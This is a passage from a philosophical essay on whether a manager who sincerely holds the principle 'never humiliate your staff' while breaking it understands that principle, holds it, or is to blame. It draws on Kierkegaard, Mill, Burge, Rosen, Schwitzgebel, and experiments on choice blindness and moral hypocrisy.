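The unseeing Anna may have become unseeing in this way. In her first year as a manager, she noticed that a man's hands shook while she read out his mistakes. She thought she ought to find another way of doing it, but decided to wait until the end of the quarter. The next quarter was busy too. She began to look at the page instead of at him. She took a leadership course and learned to speak well about dignity at work. Five years later, she sincerely thinks that a level voice humiliates nobody. The Socratic is right that she doesn't understand what her principle requires, but her failure to understand is her own doing.

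Kierkegaard sees a difficulty in tracing every breach to ignorance that the person brought upon herself. Did Anna know what she was doing when she began to obscure her understanding? If she did not, something had already obscured it, and the same question arises about that earlier time. If she did, the fault lay in her will, and ignorance does not explain at least one wrong act, that of beginning to look away.

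A Socratic might try to avoid this by saying that no single step seemed wrong to her. Waiting until the end of the quarter is ordinary, and so is looking at the page. This is plausible, and it may be how most people lose sight of what is right. But it makes her much less to blame, because she never did anything she recognised as wrong. Kierkegaard would reject this reply because he thinks a person must do the good the moment she knows it, so the first postponement is already a failure.

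He also makes a stronger claim than his account of gradual obscuring needs. Christianity teaches, he says, that people fail to understand what is right because they are unwilling to understand it, and that they also do wrong *although* they understand it, which he calls defiance. He offers no argument that would persuade a Socratic, and says that nobody can comprehend the doctrine and that people have to believe it as revelation. But his account of postponement doesn't depend on revelation. Anyone who has put off an unpleasant duty until it no longer seemed to be a duty can check it against their own experience.

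Another Anna who doesn't see the harm might never have noticed anybody's hands. She grew up in a family where people announced one another's mistakes at dinner and laughed, and it has never occurred to her that this could hurt. Both Annas say the same things about their meetings and mean them. If a colleague explained what it is like to sit there and listen, the one who never noticed would probably be surprised, while the one who taught herself not to notice would be more likely to have an answer ready. However, people also have answers ready to questions they have considered honestly.

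## Holding a principle one only partly understands

The Anna who grew up with teasing at the dinner table has never noticed that her meetings hurt anyone. She sincerely says "never humiliate the people who work for you", and most people would say that she has a good rule and a blind spot. Claim (2), that whoever holds a principle grasps what it means, implies instead that she never really held the rule, because she doesn't grasp what it requires. That conclusion is harsh, given her sincerity, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

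### Mill's Christians

John Stuart Mill thought most of his neighbours were in a similar position. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he lists what every Christian believes: that the poor and humble are blessed, and that people should not judge others, should love their neighbours as themselves, and should give their coat to someone who takes their cloak. Yet he says that hardly one Christian in a thousand tests his own conduct by these maxims, and that the rest follow the custom of their nation, class or church and look to "Mr. A and B" to see how far to go in obeying Christ.

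Mill thinks these people are sincere. They believe the maxims as people believe what they have always heard praised and never heard discussed, "just up to the point to which it is usual to act upon them". He thinks this is because nobody argues with them. The early Christians had to defend their creed against enemies, which kept its meaning alive for them. People who inherit a creed that nobody around them disputes forget the reasons for it, and often its meaning too.

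This example does not yet refute claim (2), because a Victorian churchgoer knew what giving away a coat would involve. Perhaps he believed the whole maxim, but so weakly that he followed custom whenever the two conflicted. In that case, his behavior counts against claim (3), that people act on the principles they hold and grasp. Or perhaps he did not hold the maxim he recited, and used the words of the gospel to express a less demanding principle that he firmly believed and understood, such as "be as generous as respectable people are".

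"Love your neighbour as yourself" is a better example than the coat, because a man who decides to keep his coat has at least thought of giving it up. Someone can say "love your neighbour" for decades without ever thinking of the family in the basement as his neighbours. Mill seems to have such people in mind when he says that the maxims require countless things that believers never think of doing.

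The theologian John Henry Newman drew a related distinction in his *Grammar of Assent* of 1870. Someone gives notional assent to a proposition when she accepts it as a general idea, and real assent when she has a vivid impression of what it is about. A schoolboy may learn lines of Homer or Horace and think them rather fine, then be deeply moved by them years later, after some experience of life. For Newman, both are assent, and someone who assents notionally isn't half-hearted or pretending.

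Newman's distinction is close to Cheng Yi's contrast between the man whom a tiger had mauled and the villagers who had only heard of tigers. But a person can have a vivid impression of a wrong without knowing what a rule against it covers, and the impression may even make that harder to learn. If Anna's schoolmates once mocked her accent, she may have a vivid idea of humiliation and, for that reason, never consider that someone can humiliate a person in a calm voice.

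### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge gave what has become the standard example of believing something one only partly understands. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it is in his wrists and fingers, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

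We would naturally say that he believed he had *arthritis* in his thigh and was wrong, even though he didn't know something quite basic about what arthritis is. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same history and sensations, in a community where doctors use the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he says the same sentence and is right, but his belief is not about arthritis. The man is the same inside in both stories, so what he believes must depend partly on how the people around him use the word.

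If this is correct, Anna can believe that one must never humiliate one's staff even though she is wrong about what humiliation includes, because she means by the word what English speakers mean by it. What she believes then goes beyond what she could work out for herself. *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) allows for this by distinguishing two uses of belief reports. One of them can ascribe to a person a content that goes beyond her cognitive or conscious capacities, and is used to report what she in fact believes, whether or not she knows it.

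A defender of claim (2) can describe Anna's case differently. In *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, Moya and Grimaltos (2013) argue that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and they distinguish what a sentence conventionally means from the content of the belief a person expresses with it. Anna's sentence forbids humiliation, but, like the churchgoer with the smaller maxim, she may be using it to express a belief that forbids only shouting and mockery. She understands that rule completely and has never broken it.

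How people respond to correction is some evidence about which description is right. Burge's patient drops the claim about his thigh rather than insisting that he was right in his own sense of "arthritis". When a colleague convinces Anna that her readings are humiliating, she might say, "then I have been breaking my own rule for years", which treats the rule as having covered the readings all along. If she instead says, "that isn't what I meant by it", she probably held the smaller rule.

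This evidence is not conclusive, because Anna might adopt the wider rule on the spot and then believe she had held it all along. It would help to know how she used the rule before anyone corrected her. Suppose she once wondered whether a joke in a farewell speech would humiliate the man who was leaving, and asked his closest friend. She was then treating "humiliate" as a word she could misapply. Somebody whose rule was only a list of forbidden acts, such as shouting and mocking accents, would have had no reason to ask.

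### Believing what the teacher says

Unlike Burge's patient, who has lived with the disease, the Anna who borrows her principle has only a sentence from a training course. Her belief is what the anthropologist Sperber, in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, calls reflective rather than intuitive. Intuitive beliefs are the basic kind, and people frame them in concepts they have without instruction. People hold reflective beliefs because of *other* beliefs, which either supply arguments for them or describe their source as reliable.

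People can hold a reflective belief that they only half understand. Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* describes a child who hears for the first time that there are negative numbers. They don't seem to fit her idea of numbers. But she knows that they have a minus sign and that she can do arithmetic with them, and she doesn't question her teacher's authority. So in a sense she believes they exist.

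François Recanati responded to Sperber's view in "Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?" (1997). Sperber thought that what such a child accepts does not yet have a definite meaning, and that her attitude to it differs from ordinary belief. Recanati denied both claims. He argued that a word she half understands has a definite content when she uses it, because it means whatever it means to the people she defers to. Her belief is therefore an ordinary one, he thought, although she can't say exactly what she believes.

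Claim (2) is hard to defend on either account, unless its defender insists that only intuitive beliefs count as holding something. Recanati's account seems to fit Anna's sentence better, since her trainers meant something definite and she meant to agree with it. But Sperber's account better explains why the sentence has so little effect on her. The child can subtract seven from four in a test without expecting to find minus three apples in the kitchen. Similarly, Anna connects her belief about humiliation with the course, the trainers and what one says to new colleagues, but not with Monday's list.

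### Taking moral principles on trust

Nobody thinks worse of Burge's patient for leaving the definition of arthritis to doctors, but leaving right and wrong to other people seems odder. In an influential 2009 example from Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently realised that it raises moral issues. She does not think about them herself. When a friend she knows to be trustworthy tells her that eating meat is wrong, she believes it.

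Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which is more than knowing that something is wrong. A person who understands *why* an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case when the reasons are slightly different. Eleanor can't do this, so if someone offers her oysters while her friend is away, she can't tell whether eating them would be wrong. And when she refuses a steak, she doesn't do so for the reasons that make eating it wrong, so Hills thinks her refusal has less moral worth than it might have had.

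This is a good objection to *stopping* where Eleanor stops, but it doesn't support claim (2), because it assumes that Eleanor believes eating meat is wrong. Hills allows, at least for the sake of argument, that Eleanor may even know this. Eleanor lacks a better way of holding the belief.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by asking who bears the risk. Suppose Anna has good evidence that the trainers judge these matters more reliably than she does. If she still relies on her own judgment, she is more likely to wrong somebody. Working everything out for herself might be admirable, but her mistakes in the meantime would harm her staff. Enoch's argument seems right about people who know they have poor judgment. It also fits ordinary life, where a manager doesn't shirk her responsibility by asking a tactful friend to read a harsh email before she sends it.

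The argument requires Anna to know who the better judges are, which is much harder in ethics than in medicine, where examinations and survival rates help identify them. Her rule is easier than most because the people in the room know better than she does how it feels to hear one's mistakes read aloud, and she can ask them. Their answer would give her most of what she needs to decide whether that feeling amounts to the kind of humiliation her rule forbids, though it wouldn't settle the question.

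If Anna took the principle on trust, then she deferred too little, because she never asked the trainers what the rule excluded. Eleanor at least stops eating meat, because her friend told her which act was wrong. Anna's trainers gave her a general principle, and someone who takes a general principle on trust still has to apply it or find somebody to apply it for her.

### How little is too little

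Holding a principle requires some understanding of it. Suppose that a visitor who speaks no Danish learns a Danish sentence by ear, and a friend she trusts tells her that it states an important moral truth. She may believe that the sentence is true, but she doesn't hold the principle, since for all she knows it is about keeping promises or burying the dead. So claim (2) is right if it only means that some understanding is required. But the four claims about Anna contradict each other only if claim (2) means something stronger, that anyone who holds the principle sees that it covers cases like the list.

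The stronger version is too demanding because people's understanding of a principle is usually incomplete in some way. They may be unable to apply it, explain it, or feel that it matters.

Everyone fails to apply their principles in some cases, so if holding a principle required getting every case right, nobody would hold any. Nobody who accepts "never humiliate the people who work for you" could list in advance everything it forbids, and people who agree on the rule will disagree about a joke in a farewell speech. It seems enough that a person gets some clear cases right and treats the others as having right answers. The unseeing Anna meets this standard, but the borrowing Anna meets it only if she would recognise a clear case, such as mocking somebody's accent, without calling the trainers.

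A person can also hold a principle without being able to explain it. A school caretaker may have worked for thirty years without ever making a child look foolish. Asked why humiliation is wrong, he may only be able to say that you don't do that to people. It would be perverse to say that he doesn't hold the principle but that the amoralist Ruth does, when she explains it brilliantly and breaks it every week.

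Ruth applies the rule and explains it, but feels nothing about it. Whether she fully understands it depends on the old dispute about internalism, but the answer makes little difference here. If caring is part of understanding, she understands the rule less well than she seems to. If it isn't, she understands the rule but lacks the commitment that holding it requires. Either way, there is good reason to deny that she holds the rule, and no comparable reason to deny that the caretaker does.

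### Asking people for their reasons

Psychologists have tested how well people can explain what they value. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, explains that a belief is a truism only if people agree with it strongly and have few arguments to support it.

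Three experiments tested this indirectly, by checking whether people changed their ratings of a value's importance after analysing their reasons for it. Someone who rates helpfulness as very important because of reasons she already has should give about the same rating after reviewing them, but someone with few reasons may change hers. In the first experiment, analysing their reasons for particular values caused participants to change their ratings. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters had not given participants supporting reasons. The third found the same effect across people who differed in various psychological traits. It also found that ratings given after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings given before it, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to the company they are in.

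These results suggest that many people have few ready reasons for values they rate highly. Another possibility is that people have reasons they can't easily put into words, so when asked, they give whatever comes to mind and adjust their rating to match. The second experiment does not rule this out, since participants who had just received good arguments would have had better reasons to give. The finding about high self-monitors slightly supports this explanation, because their first, unexamined ratings fitted the rest of their attitudes better.

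Neither explanation implies that the participants didn't hold their values. Frost reports that Maio and Olson think values get their importance from people's strong feelings about them and memories of acting on them. The caretaker has many such feelings and memories.

Mill wrote that beliefs without conviction behind them tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio recalls that William McGuire found this in the 1960s with beliefs such as the idea that it is good to brush one's teeth every day. People agreed strongly, couldn't say why, and changed their minds after reading a paragraph or two of counterargument. Maio wondered whether people would hold on more firmly to a value they felt passionate about, so he wrote a couple of pages attacking equality. He remembers that ratings of equality moved by about 30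 to 50 per cent, though he isn't sure of the figures.

People can also prepare for such an attack. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that participants who had first argued for equality or rebutted objections to it were less persuaded by a later message against it than participants who had done neither. This is close to Mill's remedy, which was for teachers to confront their pupils with the difficulties of a doctrine as vividly as a determined opponent would. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* adds that the more widely people share a value, the less likely they are to have reflected on it critically. This presumably applies to "Never humiliate your staff", since few managers have met anyone who openly defends humiliating staff.

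Someone who breaks her principles may be more likely to follow them if she thinks about the reasons for them. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) asked some participants to think about the reasons for their views on equality, and others only to rate how important equality was. Then, in what looked like a separate study, participants divided points between their own team and another team. Those who had thought about their reasons divided the points more equally, although they had a substantial incentive to favour their own team.

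Thinking about reasons did not work by making equality seem more important. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that participants in that earlier study who included more concrete instances among their reasons, such as affirmative action at work, also acted more equally. This is only a correlation, and those participants may have cared more about equality to begin with. So the later study's first two experiments varied the instances directly. Some participants considered workplace discrimination against women, a typical case of inequality, and others considered workplace discrimination against left-handed people, an unusual one. Participants who considered the women's case divided points more equally in the team task than those who considered the left-handers' case or did a task that merely brought equality to mind. The teams had nothing to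 do with sex or handedness.

Almost all students from the same university said that both kinds of discrimination were highly unacceptable. So students could see that equality applies to left-handers when asked, but thinking about left-handers did less to make them act equally afterwards. Dividing points in a laboratory is very different from running a team for five years. Still, the result suggests that how far a principle guides someone depends partly on which examples she has in mind. This may be true of Anna, whose examples of humiliation are all loud.

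Having the right example in mind is not always enough, though. Frost describes a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson asked theology students to give a short talk in a nearby building. On the way, each student passed a man who seemed ill. Of the students who were on time, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with only 10 per cent of those who were late. It made no difference whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. These students could surely explain the parable, but the figures don't show whether the late ones saw that the man needed help and hurried on, like the angry Anna, or were too preoccupied to see that the parable applied to him.

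### Blame for a breach one does not see

The unseeing Anna acts against her principle but not against her own judgment, so advice for akratic people won't help her. She could resolve every Sunday to be strong, keep every resolution, and still read out the list, because doing so doesn't look to her like a temptation. She needs somebody to tell her about the man whose hands shake.

It is less clear whether her staff may blame her. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that they may do so only if her ignorance goes back to something she did while knowing that it was wrong. Hartford (2020), in *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness*, discusses this view, which she calls volitionism. The argument can be set out as follows:

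- Someone who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
- She is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance results from an earlier wrong for which she is to blame, such as refusing to listen.
- If she did not know that the earlier act was wrong either, the same question arises about that ignorance.
- So blame has to begin with an act that she knew, all things considered, she should not do.

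As Rosen put it, "Our first sin must be a knowing sin." The argument rests on fairness. Blame is a burden, and Neil Levy, who shares Rosen's view, thinks it is unfair to impose that burden on someone who had no conscious opportunity to avoid doing wrong. People don't choose what seems true to them, so it is hard to see what Anna should have done differently on a Monday when nothing seemed wrong to her.

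On this view, the angry Anna is to blame. So is the Anna who taught herself not to notice the shaking hands, because her ignorance began when she knowingly put the matter off. The Anna from the teasing family is blameless.

Rosen counts an act as akratic only if the person keeps her judgment undiminished while she acts against it. Someone who talks herself into thinking that the reading is reasonable is an ordinary "moral weakling", and the argument excuses her unless something she did earlier was akratic. Volitionists often stress that genuine akrasia is rare. If Hare were right that nobody freely acts against a sincere judgment of what she ought to do, the argument would imply that nobody is to blame for anything, because there would be no knowing wrongs to ground the blame.

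William FitzPatrick replied with the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his treatment of poor families is permissibly aggressive. Potter knows all the facts but applies bad standards to them. FitzPatrick thinks we should ask what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid or remedy his ignorance. Potter's ignorance comes from vices such as arrogance, dismissiveness and lack of curiosity, and FitzPatrick holds that people keep shaping their characters by their choices. He therefore considers Potter blameworthy, even if Potter never knowingly did wrong.

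Levy agrees that this is the right question but gives the opposite answer. He argues that Potter can only reason from the beliefs he has, and those beliefs give him no reason to revise his standards. Doing what FitzPatrick expects would require Potter to act against his own better judgment, which nobody can fairly demand. Hartford concludes that the debate about Potter ends in a standoff.

Anna differs from Potter because her principle is good. She already thinks it matters whether she humiliates her staff, so by her own standards she has a reason to find out whether she does. Levy could answer that she has no reason to suspect a problem, and that nobody can investigate all their assumptions. That is a fair excuse for her first few meetings, but a poor one after several years in which people went quiet when she picked up the list and two asked to be excused on Mondays. She can't claim that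 these things meant nothing by her standards, since her rule is about how she treats these people.

Hartford tries to get past the standoff by considering people who knowingly do wrong. Cyrus believes that eating meat is wrong and has tried several times to give it up, but he guiltily takes some of his aunt's beef stew. Maxine has seen the same evidence but finds every argument against eating meat silly because, without realizing it, she doesn't want to change. On the volitionist view, Cyrus is to blame and Maxine is not. Hartford asks readers to assume that eating meat is wrong, and finds it hard to believe that Cyrus is the worse of the two. She makes the same comparison between two boys who bully younger pupils at a boarding school. One is ashamed and takes part because he fears mockery, while the other enjoys it and thinks it will make men of them.

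Cyrus then gets used to his lapses. He begins to tell himself that one person's dinner makes no difference, avoids the good replies to this, and ends up eating meat as comfortably as Maxine. Hartford points out that Cyrus seems to become more blameworthy as this goes on, but that according to volitionists he becomes blameless as soon as he has convinced himself. Volitionists can respond, as they can't in Maxine's case, by tracing Cyrus's comfort back to the earlier meals, which he knew were wrong. They would have to show, though, that those meals caused the self-deception and did not merely come before it.

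Volitionists can also say that Maxine is a worse person than Cyrus but is not to blame, since blame is only one kind of moral criticism. This is consistent, but if Anna's staff may think her callous, smug and incurious, and may tell her so, it is hard to see what they would add by blaming her. Hartford favours a rival view, on which blame responds to how much moral concern a person's conduct shows. Rosen himself turned to a view of this kind in 2014 to explain why people who do wrong under a serious threat may not be to blame even though they know what they are doing.

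Ordinary opinion partly supports the volitionist. Experiments that Hartford cites found that people blame a wrongdoer less if she deliberately avoided finding out that she was doing wrong than if she knew. But this doesn't mean they excuse her entirely, and deliberately avoiding the truth is itself a knowing act.

If blame depends on how much a person cares, moral ignorance does not excuse someone who is ignorant because she doesn't care to know. Maxine is like this, and so perhaps is an Anna who hears a complaint about her meetings and decides that the man is oversensitive. Moral ignorance does at least largely excuse an Anna who cares about her staff, has had no sign that anything is wrong, and would stop as soon as somebody told her. She would still owe the man with the shaking hands an apology, as people do when they accidentally step on someone's foot. The two Annas can look the same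 to other people for years, and Anna herself may not know which one she is.

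## Whether people know which principles they hold

Anna would say at once, and sincerely, that she cares about her staff, but she may be wrong about herself. When she says "I believe you should never humiliate the people who work for you", she makes two claims, one about humiliation and one about herself. She can be right that humiliating people is wrong and still be sincerely mistaken in thinking that she holds a principle against it, just as someone can honestly but wrongly believe that he is easy-going.

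The image-conscious Anna makes this kind of mistake. She may know exactly what humiliation is and who in the room is suffering it, but she is wrong about her own motives. People usually believe what others say about their own motives.

### The shopkeeper and the child

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could be certain of having avoided this mistake. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers people who make a great sacrifice and, however strictly they examine themselves, find no motive except duty strong enough to explain it. He says that even they can't be sure that self-love wasn't secretly behind it, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

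Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why good conduct isn't enough to tell which principle a person holds. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so even a child can safely buy from him. An honest man would do this, but so would a man who only wanted a good reputation. The same is true of Anna's conduct on most days. When she thanks a junior engineer in front of the director, she treats him well and also looks good, and nobody can tell from this which of the two she wanted.

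Kant denies that people can be certain about their motives, but they can still have evidence. If the shopkeeper could overcharge a child without anyone ever finding out, and doesn't, honesty becomes the more likely explanation. Anna faces a similar test when a director who admires rigour visits, because being kind and impressing the director then require different things. Being kind wouldn't prove her motive, since she might have done it to think well of herself. This did not trouble Kant, because he was asking what duty requires, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever acted purely from duty.

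### Interpreting oneself

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers proposed an explanation of how such mistakes arise. People work out what others think and want from their words, behavior, appearance, and situation. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own attitudes in much the same way, using the same mental faculty. Anna has more evidence about herself than about her colleagues, because she can also hear her inner speech, picture things, and feel her stomach tighten. But on this view, she has to interpret these experiences, and none of them *is* a judgment or a decision. When the sentence "I would never humiliate anyone" runs through her head, she takes it to express what she thinks, as she would if a colleague had said it aloud. She interprets it so quickly that she doesn't notice doing so.

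This account fits the image-conscious Anna well. She hears herself talk warmly about dignity, remembers asking after somebody's sick child, and concludes that she cares. A stranger with the same evidence might conclude the same. Anna also likes this conclusion, which gives her a reason not to look for other evidence.

One objection is that people don't seem to infer what they want. Someone who wants a coffee just knows it. Carruthers can reply that interpreting other people often seems immediate too, as when one simply sees that a man is angry. If that is right, the feeling of immediacy is no evidence for either side. A better test is whether people given misleading evidence about themselves credit themselves with attitudes they don't have. Psychologists in Sweden have tried this with moral opinions.

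Anna may not have a definite attitude to her staff. Carruthers's account is easiest to apply if she does have one, which she then interprets correctly or incorrectly.

### Juliet's students

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case for equality compelling and argues for it with complete sincerity. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. Insightful comments surprise her more when they come from black students, and she needs more evidence to see that a black job applicant is intelligent. Juliet may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

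Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. He borrows an example from Gilbert Ryle, in which someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn others. Juliet has some of the dispositions of a person who believes in equality and lacks many others, so in his view it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are intellectually equal or that she doesn't. He compares her to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Whether that woman is honest has no good one-word answer, though one word may be enough for a particular purpose. Similarly, if someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, it is enough to say that she believes in equality, but that answer would be inadequate for a black student deciding whether to take her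 class.

Other philosophers give Juliet a definite belief, or two:

- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler say that she believes in equality, because belief is what guides a person's thoughtful responses. Gendler calls the source of her automatic reactions an "alief". Schwitzgebel answers that thought and habit are too mixed for this. Habits often respond to evidence, and Juliet's considered opinion may owe as much to her politics as to the research.
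- David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs that they themselves judge to be false, which would let him say that Juliet believes black people to be less intelligent. Schwitzgebel feels the attraction of this but thinks it leaves out what she concludes whenever she considers the evidence.
- Darrell Rowbottom suggests that beliefs like hers shift with the context. Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about nobody's intelligence. Rowbottom has since defended the idea in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*
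- Brie Gertler seems to say of such cases that the person believes both things. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless someone adds in which respects she believes each, and once they have added that, he thinks they have already given his answer.

Schwitzgebel's main argument for his view is practical. If philosophers say that people believe whatever they sincerely judge, it becomes too easy for people to think themselves free of racism because they have reached the right conclusion about race. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* similarly argues that a behaviourally demanding view of belief encourages people to examine themselves. This is a reason to *use* the word "belief" in his way, and Schwitzgebel says that he is not looking for a factually correct metaphysics. Someone who thinks there is one will want a further argument. Schwitzgebel's is that on all the leading theories a state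 counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a person's life, and a state can play part of that role.

He extends the idea to values with an example about himself. He sincerely says that family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, returns late, and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's successes at school. If his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of".

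If people can partly hold principles in this way, the four claims about Anna contradict one another only when someone asserts without qualification that she holds her principle. For some versions of Anna, it wouldn't be quite right either to say that she holds it or to deny it. The angry Anna probably isn't one of them if she reads out the list once in a temper and is otherwise considerate. Schwitzgebel suspects that his account fits some cases of akrasia, especially those in which a person goes wrong in many kinds of situation and also makes other judgments that don't fit the principle. An Anna who regularly thinks of hurt employees as oversensitive would be such a case.

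A single aim, to look like a good manager, explains everything the image-conscious Anna does, including why she is considerate on some days and not on others. This distinguishes her from in-between cases like Juliet, whose reactions and opinions really do conflict. Even if Schwitzgebel described Anna's pattern in full detail, "she doesn't hold the principle" would still seem a better summary than "kind of", because the wrongness of humiliating people doesn't help explain even her kindness.

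### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), objects to treating an avowal as only a report. A traveller who is asked whether she believes her train will be late looks at the departure board, not into her own mind, and answers once she has made up her mind about the train. Anna can likewise answer "do you believe that humiliating people is wrong?" by thinking about humiliation. On Moran's view, her answer expresses a conclusion she stands behind. Schwitzgebel agrees to the extent that avowing a belief partly commits a person to regulating her future conduct, and he adds that people have to live up to their avowals to make them true.

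Moran accepts that people can be wrong about themselves. Someone in therapy may accept, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by her brother, even though she can't think of anything he did to betray her. She then knows about her feeling much as her therapist does. Moran thinks something is missing from this kind of self-knowledge, however accurate, because she can't speak *from* the feeling.

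Carruthers and Moran partly answer different questions. Carruthers explains how Anna finds out what she thinks, and Moran explains what she is doing when she says it. But if Moran is right that Anna can often answer the question of what she thinks by making up her mind, she doesn't always need to interpret herself first.

But making up one's mind doesn't always change much else. Schwitzgebel notes that when someone tells him that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he immediately starts taking his forms to John. Many of his dispositions change at once, so in making the judgment he also comes to hold the belief. Values change more slowly and with more effort. Anna can decide in a minute that humiliating people is wrong but need years to stop doing it. So her avowal may commit her to a principle she does not yet live by. Her staff can therefore complain about the list without accusing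 her of lying, because they are holding her to the principle she avowed.

### The questionnaire that changed its mind

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people aged 17 to 69 who were walking through a park to fill in a short survey on moral questions. Half of them rated twelve general principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other half rated twelve statements about current controversies, for example that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale. Both groups used a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree").

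The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When a participant turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so somebody who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers from the first page, two of which had been reversed.

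Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed statements about current issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Altogether, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their own answer.

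Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. They did not notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time. Being wrong about one's own view on whether harming the innocent is ever permissible is more disturbing than confusing two strangers' faces.

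Many of the participants in the park had given strong ratings, which suggests that they cared about the statements. The average undetected reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but they still missed nearly a third of those at the very ends of the scale. Those who said that their moral opinions were generally strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

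Participants gained nothing by accepting a reversed answer, so temptation can't explain the results. Embarrassment might explain some of them, because the experimenter summed up each reversed answer by asking "so you do agree that...?", and it can be easier to say yes. But a participant could have said she had misread the question, and the researchers report that people seemed truly surprised when they saw how the trick worked.

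The remaining explanations are that people didn't know their own views and that they had no settled views. The results fit Carruthers's account, because the participants took a mark on a page as evidence of what they thought and built an explanation on it. However, this was very good evidence by ordinary standards, since people who see an answer in their own handwriting have little reason to suspect that the page has been altered. Moran could also say that the participants did what people normally do when asked why they hold a view. They looked for reasons concerning email or government, and found some because the questions had good reasons on both sides. Maio and Olson's participants seemed to have few reasons ready for their values, whereas these people quickly produced reasons for whichever side was marked on the page.

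Hall and colleagues warn against concluding that an attitude isn't real if its owner fails to notice its reversal. That would mean about half of Sweden had no opinion on the moral issues the country was debating most. The researchers also suggest that the reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had explained the trick. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) mentions studies in which people came to prefer, at least for a few seconds, the option they wrongly believed they had chosen.

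The experiment probably shows mainly that people hold many moral opinions loosely and overestimate how firmly they hold them. It is unclear how far this applies to a rule like Anna's. She would surely notice if her answers had been changed so that she seemed to recommend humiliating people, but she might not notice a swapped answer about whether frank criticism matters more than a colleague's comfort. Her conduct on Mondays depends at least as much on her view of that question.

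### A coin behind closed doors

In the experiments Daniel Batson began in the 1990s, people have something to gain from their choice. Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, asked 80 female students, across three small studies, to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task was dull, and the other was easy and earned a raffle ticket. The students chose alone, and the other participant would never know who had chosen. In the first study, where nobody mentioned morality, 16 out of 20 took the easy task. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that these students rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average on a nine-point scale, while those who took the dull task rated theirs at 8.4.

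The experimenters then gave participants a coin they could toss if they wished, and told them that most people thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance. Half of them tossed it. Nine out of ten of those who did ended up with the better task, the same proportion as among those who didn't. A fair coin gives a result that lopsided only about once in a hundred sets of ten tosses. Yet the people who tossed the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.11, while those who took the better task without tossing rated theirs at 3.56.

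Batson calls the motive behind this behavior "moral hypocrisy", the desire to *appear* moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. It nearly describes the image-conscious Anna. Whether it also describes her mistake about herself depends on whether the people who cheated knew what they were doing.

The experimenters labelled the sides of the coin to say who would get the better task, so that participants couldn't decide after the toss what each side meant, but people cheated as before. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, by Batson, Thompson and Chen, found no support for the idea that the high ratings came from people who won the toss honestly. The experimenters secretly watched the participants and identified the cheats, who rated their choice at 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without tossing.

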